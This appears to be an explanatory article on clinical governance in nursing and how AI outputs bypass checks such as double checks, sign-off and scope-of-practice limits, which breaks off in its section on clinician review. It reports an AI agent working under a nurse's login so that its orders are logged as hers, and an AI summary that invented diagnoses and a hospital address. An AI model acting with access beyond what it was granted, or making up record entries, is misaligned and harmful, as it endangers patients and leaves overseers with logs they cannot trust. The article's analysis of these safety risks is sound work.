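# Clinical governance in nursing and the place of AI tools within its safety checks

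## Clinical governance and the checks in nursing

Clinical governance is the structures and duties that make a health organisation accountable for the quality and safety of its care. The term comes from the English National Health Service (NHS) of the late 1990s, and health services in Ireland and Australia also use it. American hospitals do much the same under other names. Ward nurses routinely encounter it as approved procedures, limits on what one person may do alone, syringe checks by a colleague, and forms to fill in when something goes wrong.

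Artificial intelligence (AI) tools are now used in these routines to draft nursing notes, predict which patients will deteriorate, and propose doses or prepare orders. Hospitals designed their checks around people who make decisions and sign for them, so a tool's output can affect a patient without going through the checks that a human decision would. Where this can happen depends on what each check does and which error it is meant to prevent.

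### Where the idea came from

The standard definition of clinical governance comes from two NHS regional directors, Scally and Donaldson (1998). *Clinical governance and the drive for quality improvement in the new NHS in England* describes a system that makes NHS organisations accountable for continuously improving their services and safeguarding high standards, by "creating an environment in which excellence in clinical care will flourish". Scally and Donaldson took the name from corporate governance, the rules under which company boards answer to shareholders, and wanted the same rigour. The chief executive would be ultimately accountable for clinical quality, and a senior clinician would be responsible for it day to day. The board would receive regular quality reports, which would matter as much as the monthly finance reports.

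The failure that most people connect with clinical governance is children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. A public inquiry led by Ian Kennedy, an academic lawyer, ran from 1998 to 2001. It found that between 1991 and 1995 some 30 to 35 more children under one died after open-heart surgery there than would have died at a typical English unit. The death rate in that age group was probably double the national rate.

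Other centres had the same shortages of nurses and cardiologists as Bristol, so money does not explain what happened there. Bristol's clinicians recorded operations and deaths, sent returns to a national register and met to review the results, but nobody at the hospital had a duty to act on the figures. The national advisory group for specialist services believed that the health authorities or the Royal College of Surgeons was monitoring quality, while the College believed that the advisory group or the hospital trust was. The chief executive balanced the books and let it be known that staff should not bring problems to him. The trust's chairman from 1994 told the BRI Inquiry that the trust had no tradition of involving the board in the outcomes of care.

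Bristol is only part of the origin, though. The government announced its plans for quality in a white paper in December 1997, six months before the judgment against the Bristol doctors in June 1998. A week after the judgment, Smith (1998), in *All changed, changed utterly*, predicted that it would matter more to British health care than any white paper. Scally and Donaldson, publishing a week after Smith, took their examples of clinical failure from breast and cervical cancer screening. In 2001, Scally wrote that Bristol and several other high-profile failures had together prompted the change. Irvine (2004), in *Health service reforms in the United Kingdom after Bristol*, gave Bristol more weight, crediting it with ending a laissez-faire approach to clinical quality. The dates favour Scally's account of the cause, but Irvine may still be right about why the reform was so hard to resist.

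### What it changed, and what critics doubted

Until 1999 an NHS trust, the public body that runs one or more hospitals, had no statutory duty for the quality of its care. According to the explanatory notes to the *Health Act 1999*, it owed patients only the common-law duty to use reasonable care and skill. Section 18 of the Act required each trust to set up and maintain arrangements for monitoring and improving quality. The UK Government had promised in its 1998 consultation paper, *A First Class Service*, to give quality and financial duties equal weight in statute.

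In 1998 Neville Goodman, a consultant anaesthetist at another Bristol hospital, objected that the phrase "clinical governance" had no intuitive meaning. He had read Scally and Donaldson's article word by word looking for one. Vetter (2002), in *Clinical governance*, complained, similarly, that requiring boards to make formal arrangements for quality spelled out something one might have thought obvious.

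In the consultation paper, the UK Government answered part of this by listing things an outsider can look for: a named senior clinician in charge of the system, participation by all hospital doctors in audit, reporting of critical incidents and a yearly public report. In its example, patients with urinary catheters get more infections than average, so the trust's governance committee looks for the reason, perhaps finds that staff fit the catheters badly, arranges training and then watches whether the rate falls. These checks are definite enough, but nobody can inspect "an environment" in the same way, so Goodman had a point about that half of the definition.

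Goodman (2006) later raised a more serious objection. In *Clinical Governance, 1998-2006*, he noted that the health secretary was once more asking the NHS to put financial management ahead of clinical aims, and he concluded that clinical governance had not worked. One letter to a journal cannot establish that, but research on how health services in Australia and internationally follow up safety incidents suggests something similar. *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients* describes an Australian national framework that holds boards accountable for clinical governance as well as finance, and concludes that boards often do not meaningfully fulfil this responsibility because budgets and operations come first.

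Parliament repealed section 18 of the *Health Act 1999* from April 2004 and later replaced it with other duties. The current duty is Regulation 17 of regulations from 2014, which the Care Quality Commission (CQC), England's regulator of health and social care, enforces. Under CQC's *Regulation 17* guidance, a provider must audit its services, monitor and reduce risks to patients, and place overall responsibility at board level. It must also keep an accurate record, made at the time, of each patient's care and the decisions behind it. The CQC must refuse to register a provider that cannot show it will comply.

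The United States has no single counterpart. Hospitals must meet federal Conditions of Participation to receive payment from Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) checks compliance by survey, but most hospitals show it through accreditation by a private body such as the Joint Commission. Each state has a nurse practice act, a law that defines what nurses may do, and a board of nursing that licenses and disciplines them. Inside the hospital, a nursing practice committee writes and approves the procedures that nurses follow.

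### The checks, one by one

A protocol is an approved written procedure for a defined clinical situation. The usual protocol for low blood sugar in England starts at a reading below 4 millimoles per litre. If the patient is awake and can swallow, the nurse gives 15 to 20 grams of fast-acting carbohydrate, waits 10 to 15 minutes and tests again. Protocols help prevent nurses from forgetting or improvising steps, for instance when they are tired on a night shift and have not seen the problem for months.

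According to the General Practitioners Committee's *Patient Group Directions Patient Specific Directions* (2021), a nurse in England who is not a qualified prescriber may give a prescription drug only under a prescription, a written direction for a named patient, or a patient group direction; a protocol alone is not enough. A patient group direction, which vaccination clinics rely on, is an advance written authorisation that lets named nurses give a defined medicine to any patient who meets set criteria. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues national guidance, stresses in the *Context* to its guideline on these directions that using one is not a form of prescribing.

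The direction removes a delay because no prescriber has to see each patient, but it also creates a risk that someone outside the criteria gets the drug. NICE's *Recommendations* address that risk by requiring the nurse at the bedside to establish that the patient meets every inclusion criterion and no exclusion criterion. The nurse may not delegate this responsibility. A direction lapses after three years at most. It should not cover drugs that need frequent dose changes, and NICE gives insulin as an example.

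American hospitals use standing orders for the same purpose and allow them a wider range. The Code of Federal Regulations, in *42 CFR 482.24* (2020), requires medical staff and the leaders of nursing and pharmacy to approve each order and review it regularly, and the order must agree with nationally recognised, evidence-based guidelines. CMS added the joint approval requirement in the Federal Register's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Reform of Hospital and Critical Access Hospital Conditions* (2012). In an earlier letter, CMS had withdrawn a note that seemed to require a new order each time, because the note might confuse emergency teams about their power to start treatment. The nurse can act before any doctor has seen the patient, but the responsible practitioner must still authenticate the order in the patient's record.

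Scope of practice is the range of work that a person's training, registration and employer allow. In the United States, nurse practice acts set the outer limits and hospital policy narrows them. In the United Kingdom, the law restricts certain acts, such as prescribing, but much otherwise depends on the nurse's own competence, for which the nurse is accountable to the Nursing and Midwifery Council. A nurse who delegates a task, often to a healthcare assistant, remains accountable for the decision to delegate and for whether that person had the necessary skill and supervision. The rules on scope and delegation are both meant to prevent tasks from being given to someone who can carry out the steps but cannot tell when something is going wrong.

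A prescription leaves the decision to treat to someone legally authorised to make it. *42 CFR 482.23* (2020), the American rule on nursing services, requires drugs to be prepared and given according to the orders of the practitioners responsible for the patient. A pharmacist then reviews the order for a dose that is wrong for the patient's weight or kidney function, an allergy, an interaction with another drug, or the same drug under two names. These are errors of knowledge, and the prescriber may be unaware of them. In American hospitals the review normally comes before the first dose. On English wards the pharmacist often sees the chart later, so a nurse may give an evening dose that no pharmacist has reviewed.

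For high-risk drugs, many hospitals add an independent double check, in which a second person works out the answer without seeing the first person's and the two then compare. The check is meant to catch slips, such as a misplaced decimal point or the wrong vial from a shelf of similar ones. Independence matters because a colleague who is asked "that's 24 units, all right?" has already heard the answer and will tend to agree. How often double checks catch errors on real wards is disputed.

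Barcode scanning helps catch mistakes that people make when they are busy. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's packaging, and the software compares both with the active order and warns of a mismatch. This protects against giving a drug to the wrong patient, giving the wrong drug, and repeating a dose that someone has already given, as long as staff scan at the bedside and do not work around the system.

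An early warning score is a number, calculated from vital signs or other data, that triggers set steps when a patient may be deteriorating. The NHS uses the National Early Warning Score, now in its second version. The nurse gives up to 3 points to each of six measurements (breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, alertness and temperature) and adds 2 if the patient is on oxygen. The patient needs an urgent review once the total reaches 5, and an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills once it reaches 7.

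This design responds to two failures. A patient can decline slowly across several shifts without any single reading causing alarm, or a nurse can notice the decline but hesitate to wake a senior doctor on a hunch. The fixed threshold addresses the hesitation, because the hospital has already decided that a score of 7 justifies the call.

Countersignature applies when the person who wrote an entry or carried out a task lacks full authority. For example, a registered nurse countersigns a student's notes. The countersignature is meant to stop a learner's mistake from standing in the record as if a qualified person had made the judgement.

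Audit and incident reporting take place after the event and cover more than one patient. In an audit, staff compare a sample of care with a standard, for example by counting how many patients on insulin had a glucose reading before each dose. Audits find habitual errors, which nobody on the ward notices because everybody makes them. In incident reporting, staff report single events, including near misses, so that the organisation can find the cause and prevent a repeat.

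Clinical audit and incident review both have weak follow-up. Scally and Donaldson admitted that clinical audit in the NHS was not a complete success. It had failed to detect serious failures, and its results often did not reach the managers who could act on them. The failures at Bristol occurred even though it held audit meetings. *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients* found the same gap in incident reviews, where often no specific post-holder was responsible for carrying out the recommendations and nobody monitored whether they had worked.

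### Three meanings of a signature

Most of these checks produce a signature, either on paper or as a click in the electronic record. Sign-off is the recorded act by which a named, authorised person accepts responsibility for an order, a note or an action. What that responsibility covers varies a good deal.

A signature can authorise an action, verify a fact or record that something was done. The doctor who signs a prescription decides that the patient should have the drug, and the nurse may not give it without that signature. The pharmacist signs to verify that the dose is suitable for this patient, and the second nurse signs to verify that the syringe holds the amount ordered. A nurse initials the chart to record that the patient received the drug at ten o'clock.

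A patient group direction involves all of these checks for one medicine. Under the NICE recommendations, the doctor and the pharmacist who sign it must verify that its clinical and pharmaceutical content is accurate and based on the best available evidence. The person who authorises the direction by signing for the organisation must establish that staff followed local procedures and met the legal requirements. The nurse who later gives the drug signs an entry in the patient's record with the date, time, dose and how the patient met the criteria.

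American practice on telephone orders similarly distinguishes what each signature means. The nurse who takes the call writes the order down. Under the guidance in *A-0457* (2013), federal inspectors check for that nurse's dated and timed signature where hospital policy requires one, and separately for the prescriber's. The nurse signs to record what they heard, but only the prescriber takes responsibility for the order by signing it, which the Code of Federal Regulations requires them to do promptly.

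Signatures cause trouble when readers mistake their meaning. A nurse's initials beside "24 units" prove only that the nurse reports giving 24 units, but an investigator may later read them as proof that the nurse considered whether the dose was sensible. Countersignatures are the most ambiguous, because the same initials can mean "I read this", "I checked this against the patient" or "I take responsibility for this". Under *A-0454*, another piece of inspectors' guidance, a practitioner who has reviewed a document can avoid this ambiguity by signing the document itself, or by writing elsewhere in the record that the review took place and signing that entry. An electronic record with a single "sign" button does not make this distinction unless someone has designed it to.

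### A change of insulin dose

Insulin is a useful example of how the whole chain of checks works, because the margin for error is small. Too much can cause confusion, seizures or death within hours, while too little leaves the patient's blood sugar high. In an invented case, a 71-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes is in an English hospital with a chest infection. She receives 20 units of long-acting insulin at 10 pm each day. Her glucose before breakfast is about 14 mmol/L, well above target, for three mornings in a row, so the ward doctor decides to raise the dose to 24 units.

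The doctor cancels the old order, since two active orders can mean two injections, and writes a new one with the product, the dose, the time and the word "units" in full. Hospitals require the full word because staff have read a handwritten "U" as a zero, which turns 24 units into 240. The doctor's signature authorises the new dose. A patient group direction could not have done so, given the NICE advice on insulin. In many American hospitals, a nurse could have adjusted some insulin doses under a standing order, within its limits.

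The pharmacist compares the new dose with the recent glucose readings and kidney tests, because failing kidneys clear insulin slowly and its effect lasts longer. The pharmacist also checks the product, because long-acting insulin comes in more than one strength and the names look alike. If the doctor wrote the order at seven in the evening, this review may not happen until the next day.

At ten o'clock the nurse who prepares the injection reads the order, tests the patient's glucose and asks whether she has eaten. The reading is 12 mmol/L and she has eaten her supper. If the reading had been 5 and she had not eaten, the nurse should have held the dose and phoned the doctor, despite the order. The nurse then takes the patient's own insulin pen, checks the label and expiry date, fits a needle and dials 24 units.

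A second nurse reads the order separately and says what the dose should be before looking at the pen, and the two nurses agree. At the bedside, the first nurse scans the wristband and the pen, and the software confirms that this patient has a current order for this product at this hour. The scan does not read the dial, so it would still succeed if the pen were wrongly set to 42, and only the second nurse would be in a position to notice the error.

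The nurse gives the injection, records the dose, time and site, and signs for giving it. The second nurse signs the same line of the chart as checker. The doctor's authorisation is a line or two above.

The last check in the chain is another glucose test, done before breakfast and, on some wards, also in the early hours. If the result is under 4 mmol/L, staff follow the protocol for low blood sugar and the doctor reconsiders the dose. If somebody made a mistake, a nurse files an incident report.

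The steps can catch different errors. The barcode scan and the second nurse's check both compare the injection with the order, so if the doctor meant 14 units and typed 24, both will confirm the wrong dose. Only three steps can catch a wrong order: the pharmacist's review, if it comes in time; the nurse stopping to ask whether the dose makes sense for this patient tonight; and the glucose test, which comes after the insulin has been given.

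### The AI tools that nurses meet

Nurses have worked with clinical decision support for decades. The term covers software that gives staff alerts, predictions or recommendations about a particular patient, and a simple allergy warning counts. The newer tools fall into a few kinds:

- Ambient scribes listen to a conversation between staff and patient and draft the record of it. The NHS calls them ambient voice technology.
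- Deterioration predictions estimate from the electronic record how likely a patient is to become seriously ill, often from far more data than an early warning score uses. A nurse can add up an early warning score by hand, but can seldom retrace one of these estimates.
- Drafting tools write replies to patients' messages, handover notes and discharge summaries for a member of staff to edit and send.
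- Camera monitoring analyses video from a patient's room and alerts staff when, for example, someone at risk of falling starts to leave the bed.
- AI agents take actions in other software. In the insulin case, an agent might read the three morning results, prepare the order for 24 units and place it in the doctor's queue, or, with wider permissions, submit the order itself.

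## How AI outputs get around existing checks

An AI output bypasses a governance check when it affects a patient's care without going through that check, or when staff sign off the check without doing it. The second kind of bypass is harder to spot because every signature can be in place.

AI outputs get around existing checks by seven main routes, which defeat different checks. Inquests and a public inquiry have examined camera monitoring closely, and a journalist has traced one false AI summary through a patient's record. Compromised double checks, bulk approvals and agents that use a nurse's login are less likely to leave such evidence, so concern about them is based mainly on how the software and the checks work.

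### Tools that nobody approved

A nurse who is behind with the notes can paste the day's observations into a chatbot on a phone and copy the answer into the record. A new health IT system in an English hospital should have a clinical safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Nobody has written one for the chatbot or told the nurse what the tool tends to get wrong. The pasted text looks the same as text the nurse typed, so if it contributes to harm, the people who review the incident may never learn that an AI tool was involved.

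In June 2025 NHS England, the national body that oversees the service, emailed hospitals and general practitioners (GPs) to warn that unapproved AI software in breach of minimum standards could put patients at risk. Sky News first reported the warning, and *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) confirmed it. The email was specifically about ambient scribes. Earlier that year Wes Streeting, then health secretary, said he had heard "down the pub" of clinicians using ambient AI to record notes before their practice or trust had caught up with them.

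A minister's pub conversation suggests that some staff use unapproved AI tools but gives no idea how common this is. Staff surveys are of limited help. Respondents have to admit to breaking an employer's rule, which probably lowers the figures, and many staff do not know which tools their employer has approved. Asking about AI use in general avoids the need for that admission but also counts approved tools.

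Streeting did not encourage the practice, but he took it as a sign that staff were "crying out for this stuff". That seems fair, because nurses who use their own phones for notes are usually trying to get through their work. If a hospital only forbids the tool, they still have the same reason to use it.

### Approved tools put to new uses

A safety case covers a stated use, so staff must assess a changed tool or a new use again before it goes live. This rule, called change control, is easy to overlook when a supplier adds a function in a routine update or a second ward asks for the same tool, because the tool already counts as approved.

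A small added feature can change a tool's purpose, though the nurse using it may see only another button. Brendan Delaney, a professor of medical informatics at Imperial College London, told Nolan that software takes on the purpose of a medical device when it summarises a conversation instead of just recording it.

The clearest documented example of a new use involves Oxevision, a camera system that monitors patients in their rooms on mental health wards. The Lampard Inquiry, a public inquiry into at least 2,000 deaths among mental health patients in Essex from 2000 to 2023, asked trusts elsewhere in England how they had used the system. Its *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026) sets out four of the replies.

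In June 2021, North East London NHS Foundation Trust began piloting a monitoring system in a seclusion suite, where staff isolate a patient who may harm others. The safety case found "no high-level risks" and recommended going ahead. It is dated 4 June, so by the trust's dates the pilot can have supplied only a few days of evidence. The trust then ordered the system for every inpatient ward at one of its hospitals. Between March 2023 and mid-2024, it introduced full monitoring in the bedrooms of 13 wards.

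Staff already keep a close watch on patients in seclusion, whereas a patient in a bedroom may be alone for long periods, and the bedroom is the one fairly private place on the ward. The Lampard Inquiry mentions no second safety case for the bedrooms, though one may exist. However, the trust kept revising its operating procedure, and version 38, from October 2023, required patients to opt in and left the cameras off by default outside seclusion and similar areas.

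The trust reviewed the whole arrangement in 2025, when the contract came up for renewal. The review found insufficient evidence that the system achieved its purposes and little evidence that patients had freely given informed consent. It recommended ending the system's use in bedrooms, where the first cameras had been in place for more than two years.

Other trusts made different choices. East London limited the cameras to seclusion areas. Oxford Health suspended testing twice during its pilot and, in its report on the pilot, asked for more openness from the supplier. It still expanded the system in 2022 and now has it in 25 of its 26 mental health wards.

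NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care*, published in February 2025, says that providers must define the setting in which they will use a technology and repeat their assessments if they later change or expand that setting. NSUN, a network of mental health service users, called the principles "vague and disappointing" because they urge trusts to act but do not oblige them to.

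### Drafts that later checks treat as fact

GP practices in England regularly receive letters from hospitals. A member of staff, often called a medical summariser, picks out the diagnoses and enters them in the patient's record as codes, which other services then rely on. A diabetes code, for example, puts the patient on the list for yearly eye screening, and nobody at the screening service needs to read the letter.

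Nolan reported a case from a London practice where an AI tool did the first part of this work. A healthy man in his mid-twenties received an invitation to diabetic eye screening, although he had never had diabetes. He thought it was probably an administrative mistake. The next day, at a blood test he had already booked, the nurse questioned the diagnosis. He said he was not diabetic, and they looked through his notes together.

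The diagnosis came from a summary labelled "generated by Annie AI". Annie is a tool from Anima Health, which sells document-handling software to GP practices. The man had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis around the time the summary appeared, but the summary did not mention this. It listed chest pain and shortness of breath, attributed to "likely angina due to coronary artery disease", a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes from late the previous year, and several drugs with their doses. All of this was false. It gave the letter's source as "Health Hospital", at 456 Care Road in "Health City", with an invented postcode.

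An address like that suggests that the software made up text to fill gaps rather than mixing up two patients. But Anima did not answer Nolan's questions, so the cause of the error is unknown.

Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the NHS, said that a human summariser reviewing the output had noticed the mistake and was working on a corrected version, but became distracted and saved the original. He called this a "one-off case of human error" at a practice that made limited use of supervised AI. He described Anima's software, Annie, as NHS-approved and said that it only suggests codes and a summary, which a person must review before anyone acts on the document or files it. Anima had registered Annie in the lowest-risk class of medical device, which also depends on a clinician reviewing the output.

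If Noble is right, the reviewer read the draft properly and spotted the error, and the failure came during saving. The software's design therefore matters more than his explanation suggests. Had the system kept every AI draft out of the record until someone confirmed a final version, a distracted summariser would have left a letter unfiled, which is a much safer mistake. Another NHS worker told Nolan that such errors are "fairly inevitable" when a tool produces completely inaccurate summaries. This is compatible with Noble's account, because the more mistakes a tool makes, the more chances reviewers have to let one through.

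Once the summary was in the record, it presumably led to the screening invitation. A nurse and the patient then discovered the error when they talked. The NHS worker pointed out that many elderly or less literate patients might not have noticed anything wrong, and a patient who had some of the listed illnesses might have missed the false ones. Besides wasting an appointment, the false entry could have led an emergency department doctor to treat a young man's chest pain as known heart disease, or to continue drugs he had never taken.

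### A second checker who has seen the answer

An independent double check works because an error gets through only if two people separately make the same mistake. If an AI tool shows both of them its answer first, they may both accept the same wrong answer. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, makes this more likely.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a nurse checking an insulin pen alone overlooks a wrongly set dial one time in 20. Two nurses checking independently would both overlook it one time in 400. The ward then introduces an app that photographs the dial and displays the number, and the app misreads one wrong dial in 50. The app is more accurate than either nurse, but if both nurses simply accept its number, a wrong dose will get through one time in 50, eight times as often as before.

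If the nurses instead read the dial first and the app reads it last, an error gets through only if all three misread it. If their errors are independent, this happens one time in 20,000. Real errors are never fully independent, since poor light can mislead both nurses and the camera. Even so, the app can strengthen or undermine the check, depending on when it displays its answer.

The chart has two signatures in either case, so an auditor who counts signatures will find full compliance. To detect the problem, somebody would have to watch the nurses at work or test whether they catch a planted error.

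The same thing can happen higher up the chain. If a doctor takes a dose from an AI recommendation and the pharmacist's screen shows a reassuring assessment from the same model, their two signatures represent only one opinion.

### Monitoring in place of observation

On a mental health ward, the clinical team decides how often staff must see each patient, from roughly once an hour to constant one-to-one company. These observations are partly for physical safety, but they also give a nurse the chance to talk to the patient and notice a change in mood.

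Oxevision is made by LIO, formerly Oxehealth. According to the BBC's *Grave concerns over patient safety system in mental health units*, an infrared camera near the ceiling measures pulse from tiny changes in skin colour with each heartbeat, and breathing rate from the rise and fall of the chest. The system can also provide a clear video feed of up to 15 seconds. The software alerts staff on a computer or tablet when it detects unusual activity, such as a long stay in the bathroom. The manufacturer says half of England's mental health trusts have used the system, while Channel 4 News' *The mental health patients being monitored by controversial camera system* reports 40%.

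On paper, trusts have treated the cameras as an addition to the required observations. In its procedure, North East London called the system a "safety net" between observations and told staff to carry on with them as usual. Oxford Health stated in its procedure that the system would not replace clinical judgement. East London's director of nursing told the Lampard Inquiry that there was an "ongoing need to guard against substitution for in-person observation".

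The line is harder to maintain than these procedures suggest, because the system is meant to replace a small part of what staff do. The CQC's *Brief guide* (2025) for inspectors lists measuring vital signs without waking the patient as one of the intended uses. There is good reason for this, since observations can disturb sleep and harm the relationship between patients and staff, as Oxford Health's procedure noted. But a nurse who is allowed to count a sleeping patient's breaths from the office can start to feel that they have seen the patient. Priya Singh, a solicitor for bereaved families, told Channel 4 News that somebody still has to go in and ask whether the patient is distressed or wants help.

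Both safeguards failed at once in the case of Elise Sebastian, a 16-year-old patient at the St Aubyn Centre in Colchester, run by Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust. She was supposed to have one-to-one care, but the BBC reported that an inquest heard the Oxevision alert for her bedroom was on mute and she was alone for 28 minutes. Staff found her unresponsive, and she died in April 2021. The jury found that "poorly administered observations" contributed to her death, according to the BBC's *Mental health failings cited in NHS 10-year plan*.

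That finding shows that an alarm gives no protection when staff can silence it during the lapse it is meant to catch. It does not establish that staff left her alone because there was a camera in the room, since staff who neglect observations may neglect alarms for the same reasons. North East London's safety case, completed about two months after she died, considered the risk that staff would fail to act on a patient's dangerous location or activity, and rated it acceptable.

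Oxevision has also featured in the inquests of Michael Nolan and Morgan Rose-Hart, who both died in 2022. LBC's *Use of controversial cameras to monitor mental health patients to be examined* describes Sophie Alderman, 27, who killed herself in August 2022 while a patient at Rochford Hospital in Essex. Her illness included a fear of being spied on, and her mother told the inquiry that she believed the camera had added to her daughter's paranoia.

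UA.News' *Families call for ban on cameras in England's psychiatric wards*, which relays a report in The Guardian, says the inquiry heard that five patients at the Essex trust had died by suicide or unexpectedly over two years while the system was monitoring them. Peter Mant, a lawyer for more than 70 families, said that remote monitoring too often replaced direct observation. Brenda Campbell, a lawyer for other families, asked the chair, Kate Lampard, to recommend ending its use in psychiatric wards and bedrooms across the country, and said that no regulator had accepted responsibility for it. The CQC does inspect how providers use such systems, but leaves the regulation of any medical device inside them to another agency.

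A spokesperson for the Essex trust, quoted by the BBC, said that staff always use Oxevision alongside clinical assessment and with patients' consent. The trust has conceded that misuse was "possible", according to the BBC's *Trust admits 'possible' misuse of monitoring system*. It has changed its procedure and now actively seeks consent.

LIO disputes the conclusion that the system is unsafe. Laura Cozens, its head of patient safety, told the inquiry in 2025 that the system had been critical in preventing serious incidents, including falls on a dementia ward. She cited 1,774 incidents in which it had helped staff respond to a patient who might otherwise have come to serious harm. She accepted that it "may not be suitable for everyone" and that filming a patient all day was possibly a very significant invasion of privacy. In 2026 she argued that the available evidence should not be read as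 proof that the system is ineffective or without benefit.

Neither side's count is strong evidence. The 1,774 incidents come from the supplier, and the figure does not show how many of them staff would have noticed anyway. The five deaths during monitoring do not show whether more or fewer patients would have died without it. A review that NHS England commissioned from the National Institute for Health and Care Research concluded that current evidence "does not support the use of surveillance technologies" to improve safety or care quality or to reduce costs. Cozens is right that this is not evidence of harm, but a hospital that wants to introduce a tool should have to show that it works. NHS England now tells providers that have little good evidence for a tool to run a trial and an independent evaluation before full rollout.

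NHS England rules out using digital technology as a "solution" to low staffing that reduces the time staff need to spend with patients, and the CQC tells inspectors that providers should not use monitoring to reduce staff numbers. The Lampard Inquiry heard evidence on observations and technology in July 2026. According to its *October 2026 Hearing* (2026), it arranged a further hearing from 5 October to take more evidence, so that Lampard could consider interim recommendations before her final report.

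### Sign-off as a click

Sign-off is supposed to record a decision, but software can let people sign off without making one, mainly through defaults and bulk approval. A default fills in the answer in advance, so agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes several. Bulk approval lists drafts or orders on one screen with a button that signs them all.

A heavy workload tempts doctors to sign off AI outputs without reading them. If an AI tool prepares 40 items for a doctor and each needs 30 seconds of reading, reviewing them properly takes 20 minutes, while signing the whole list takes a moment. The hospital may have bought the tool to save those 20 minutes. When the doctor reads everything on a quiet day and finds nothing wrong, it becomes easier to skip the reading on a busy day.

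A nurse can safely use an "approve all" button to file routine readings that they have already checked at the bedside. The button is dangerous when the click is the only point at which a person considers each item, as it is with a new drug order.

Signing AI output without reading it carefully can leave evidence in the electronic record, unlike a spoiled double check. Many systems log when a user opened an item and when they signed it. A user who signs a dozen orders within four seconds cannot have read them carefully. A hospital will find this out only if somebody checks the timings as well as the signatures.

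### An agent under a nurse's login

An electronic record system uses each person's login to control what they can do and to record their actions under their name. If an AI agent works inside a nurse's session, it has the nurse's permissions, and its actions are logged as the nurse's. This may happen because a supplier chose the easiest way to connect the agent to the record, or because a nurse installed a browser assistant that can click and type.

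An AI agent that acts with a nurse's permissions bypasses the limits on scope of practice, because the hospital gave those permissions to a person with a particular training and registration. For patient group directions, NICE requires the nurse at the bedside to establish that the patient meets every criterion, and does not let the nurse delegate this. An agent that ticks the criteria from data in the record is doing a task that the nurse could not delegate even to a registered colleague.

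Audit and incident review also fail when the log shows a human decision where there was none. English providers must keep accurate records, and such a log is inaccurate. An investigator will ask the nurse to explain a dose that the nurse did not choose. If the agent repeats its error with 30 patients under 12 different logins, the errors will appear to come from 12 careless nurses. A separate login for the agent, linked to the person who set it to work, would at least make its actions visible.

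### The insulin dose again

The 71-year-old woman from the earlier example should receive 24 units of long-acting insulin at 10 pm, up from 20. AI outputs can get around the checks that protect her in several ways, each involving a different check.

| Route | What happens | Check that fails | What may still catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved tool | Her glucose is 5 and she has not eaten. The nurse asks a chatbot on a phone, which advises giving the dose. | Holding the dose and phoning the doctor | Overnight glucose test |
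| New use | An update to the approved glucose chart adds suggested doses. It suggests 34 units and the doctor agrees. | Fresh safety assessment of the tool | Pharmacist's review, if it comes before the injection |
| Draft treated as fact | A scribe's handover note has her eating supper. She refused it, and the night nurse relies on the note. | Asking the patient whether she has eaten | Overnight glucose test |
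| Answer shown first | An app displays "24 units" for a pen set to 42, and both nurses accept it. | Independent double check | Overnight glucose test |
| Monitoring replaces observation | A glucose sensor reads too high and stays silent. Staff have stopped doing the early-hours test. | Overnight glucose test | A nurse who sees that she is sweating or confused |
| Sign-off as a click | An agent queues the new order without cancelling the old one. The doctor approves it with 11 others, so 44 units are due. | Prescriber's decision | Pharmacist, or a nurse who questions two orders |
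| Agent under a login | In an American hospital with a standing order, an agent raises the dose in the nurse's name. | Nurse's judgement that the standing order applies | Pharmacist, or the nurse who gives the injection |

The overnight test is the fallback in three of these cases, although it comes after the insulin has been given. A ward that lets a sensor replace that test therefore weakens its protection against the other errors too. A hospital that assesses each tool separately could easily miss this, because the sensor and the dial-reading app might each look acceptable if the other safeguards stayed in place.

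### Pressure and design

AI outputs bypass some checks because staff are under pressure, and others because of how the tool was built or configured. The difference matters when a hospital decides what to fix. To tell them apart, the hospital can consider whether a rested nurse with plenty of time would do the check properly. If so, pressure is the likely explanation. If even that nurse would have no real opportunity to do it, the fault is in the design.

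The use of unapproved chatbots and skipped observations result mostly from pressure on staff. Design is the problem when an agent acts under a nurse's login, since the nurse may not know there was anything to check. It is also the problem when an app shows its answer first, because a nurse cannot forget a number after seeing it, and when a tool gains a new function, because ward staff have no practical way of knowing what its safety case covers. Bulk approval results from both pressure and design, because the supplier provides the button and a heavy workload gives staff a reason to press it.

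Real cases seldom divide neatly into individual mistakes and system faults. Noble put the diabetic screening case down to "human error" by one distracted person, and the natural response to that would be to remind staff to take care. The same facts also point to a fault in the software, which let an uncorrected draft into the record. In Elise Sebastian's case, somebody on the ward silenced the alert, but the system allowed staff to silence it for a patient who needed constant company. The Essex trust told the coroner that it had since changed the alert system, which suggests that it saw part of the problem there.

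Managers can also create a bypass through staffing, without changing the software. If they plan a night shift on the assumption that cameras will cover some of the observations, the nurses on duty will feel pressure because of a decision that managers made earlier. Democracy for Sale's *Is it safe?* reported that one trust dismissed three people after a patient's death in March 2023, and that the trust said the technology was never designed to replace staff responsibilities. Whether dismissal was a sufficient response depends partly on whether the ward had enough staff that night to do the observations in person.

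## The view that clinician review is the safeguard

Many bypasses would do no harm if the person who signed had read the AI output properly, so one approach is to rely on that person. The output then counts as a draft or advice, and the safeguard is the qualified professional who reviews it before it affects a patient. Regulators in Britain and the United States already use this idea to decide which tools count as medical devices.

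### The case for relying on the reviewer

The reviewing clinician usually knows the patient. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns that an AI scribe can mistake a patient's hypothetical statement for a confirmed diagnosis. A nurse who heard the patient say "if it turns out to be diabetes" can correct the note in seconds. A regulator who tests the product beforehand can measure how often it makes such mistakes but cannot correct them in an individual patient's notes.

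A reviewer can also catch mistakes that nobody predicted. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, worked on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent body that advises the UK's device regulator. In the press release *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), he said that generative AI can behave differently in different circumstances and can change after deployment, so a single approval is not enough. He was arguing for continuous monitoring, but his reasoning also supports having a person review each output.

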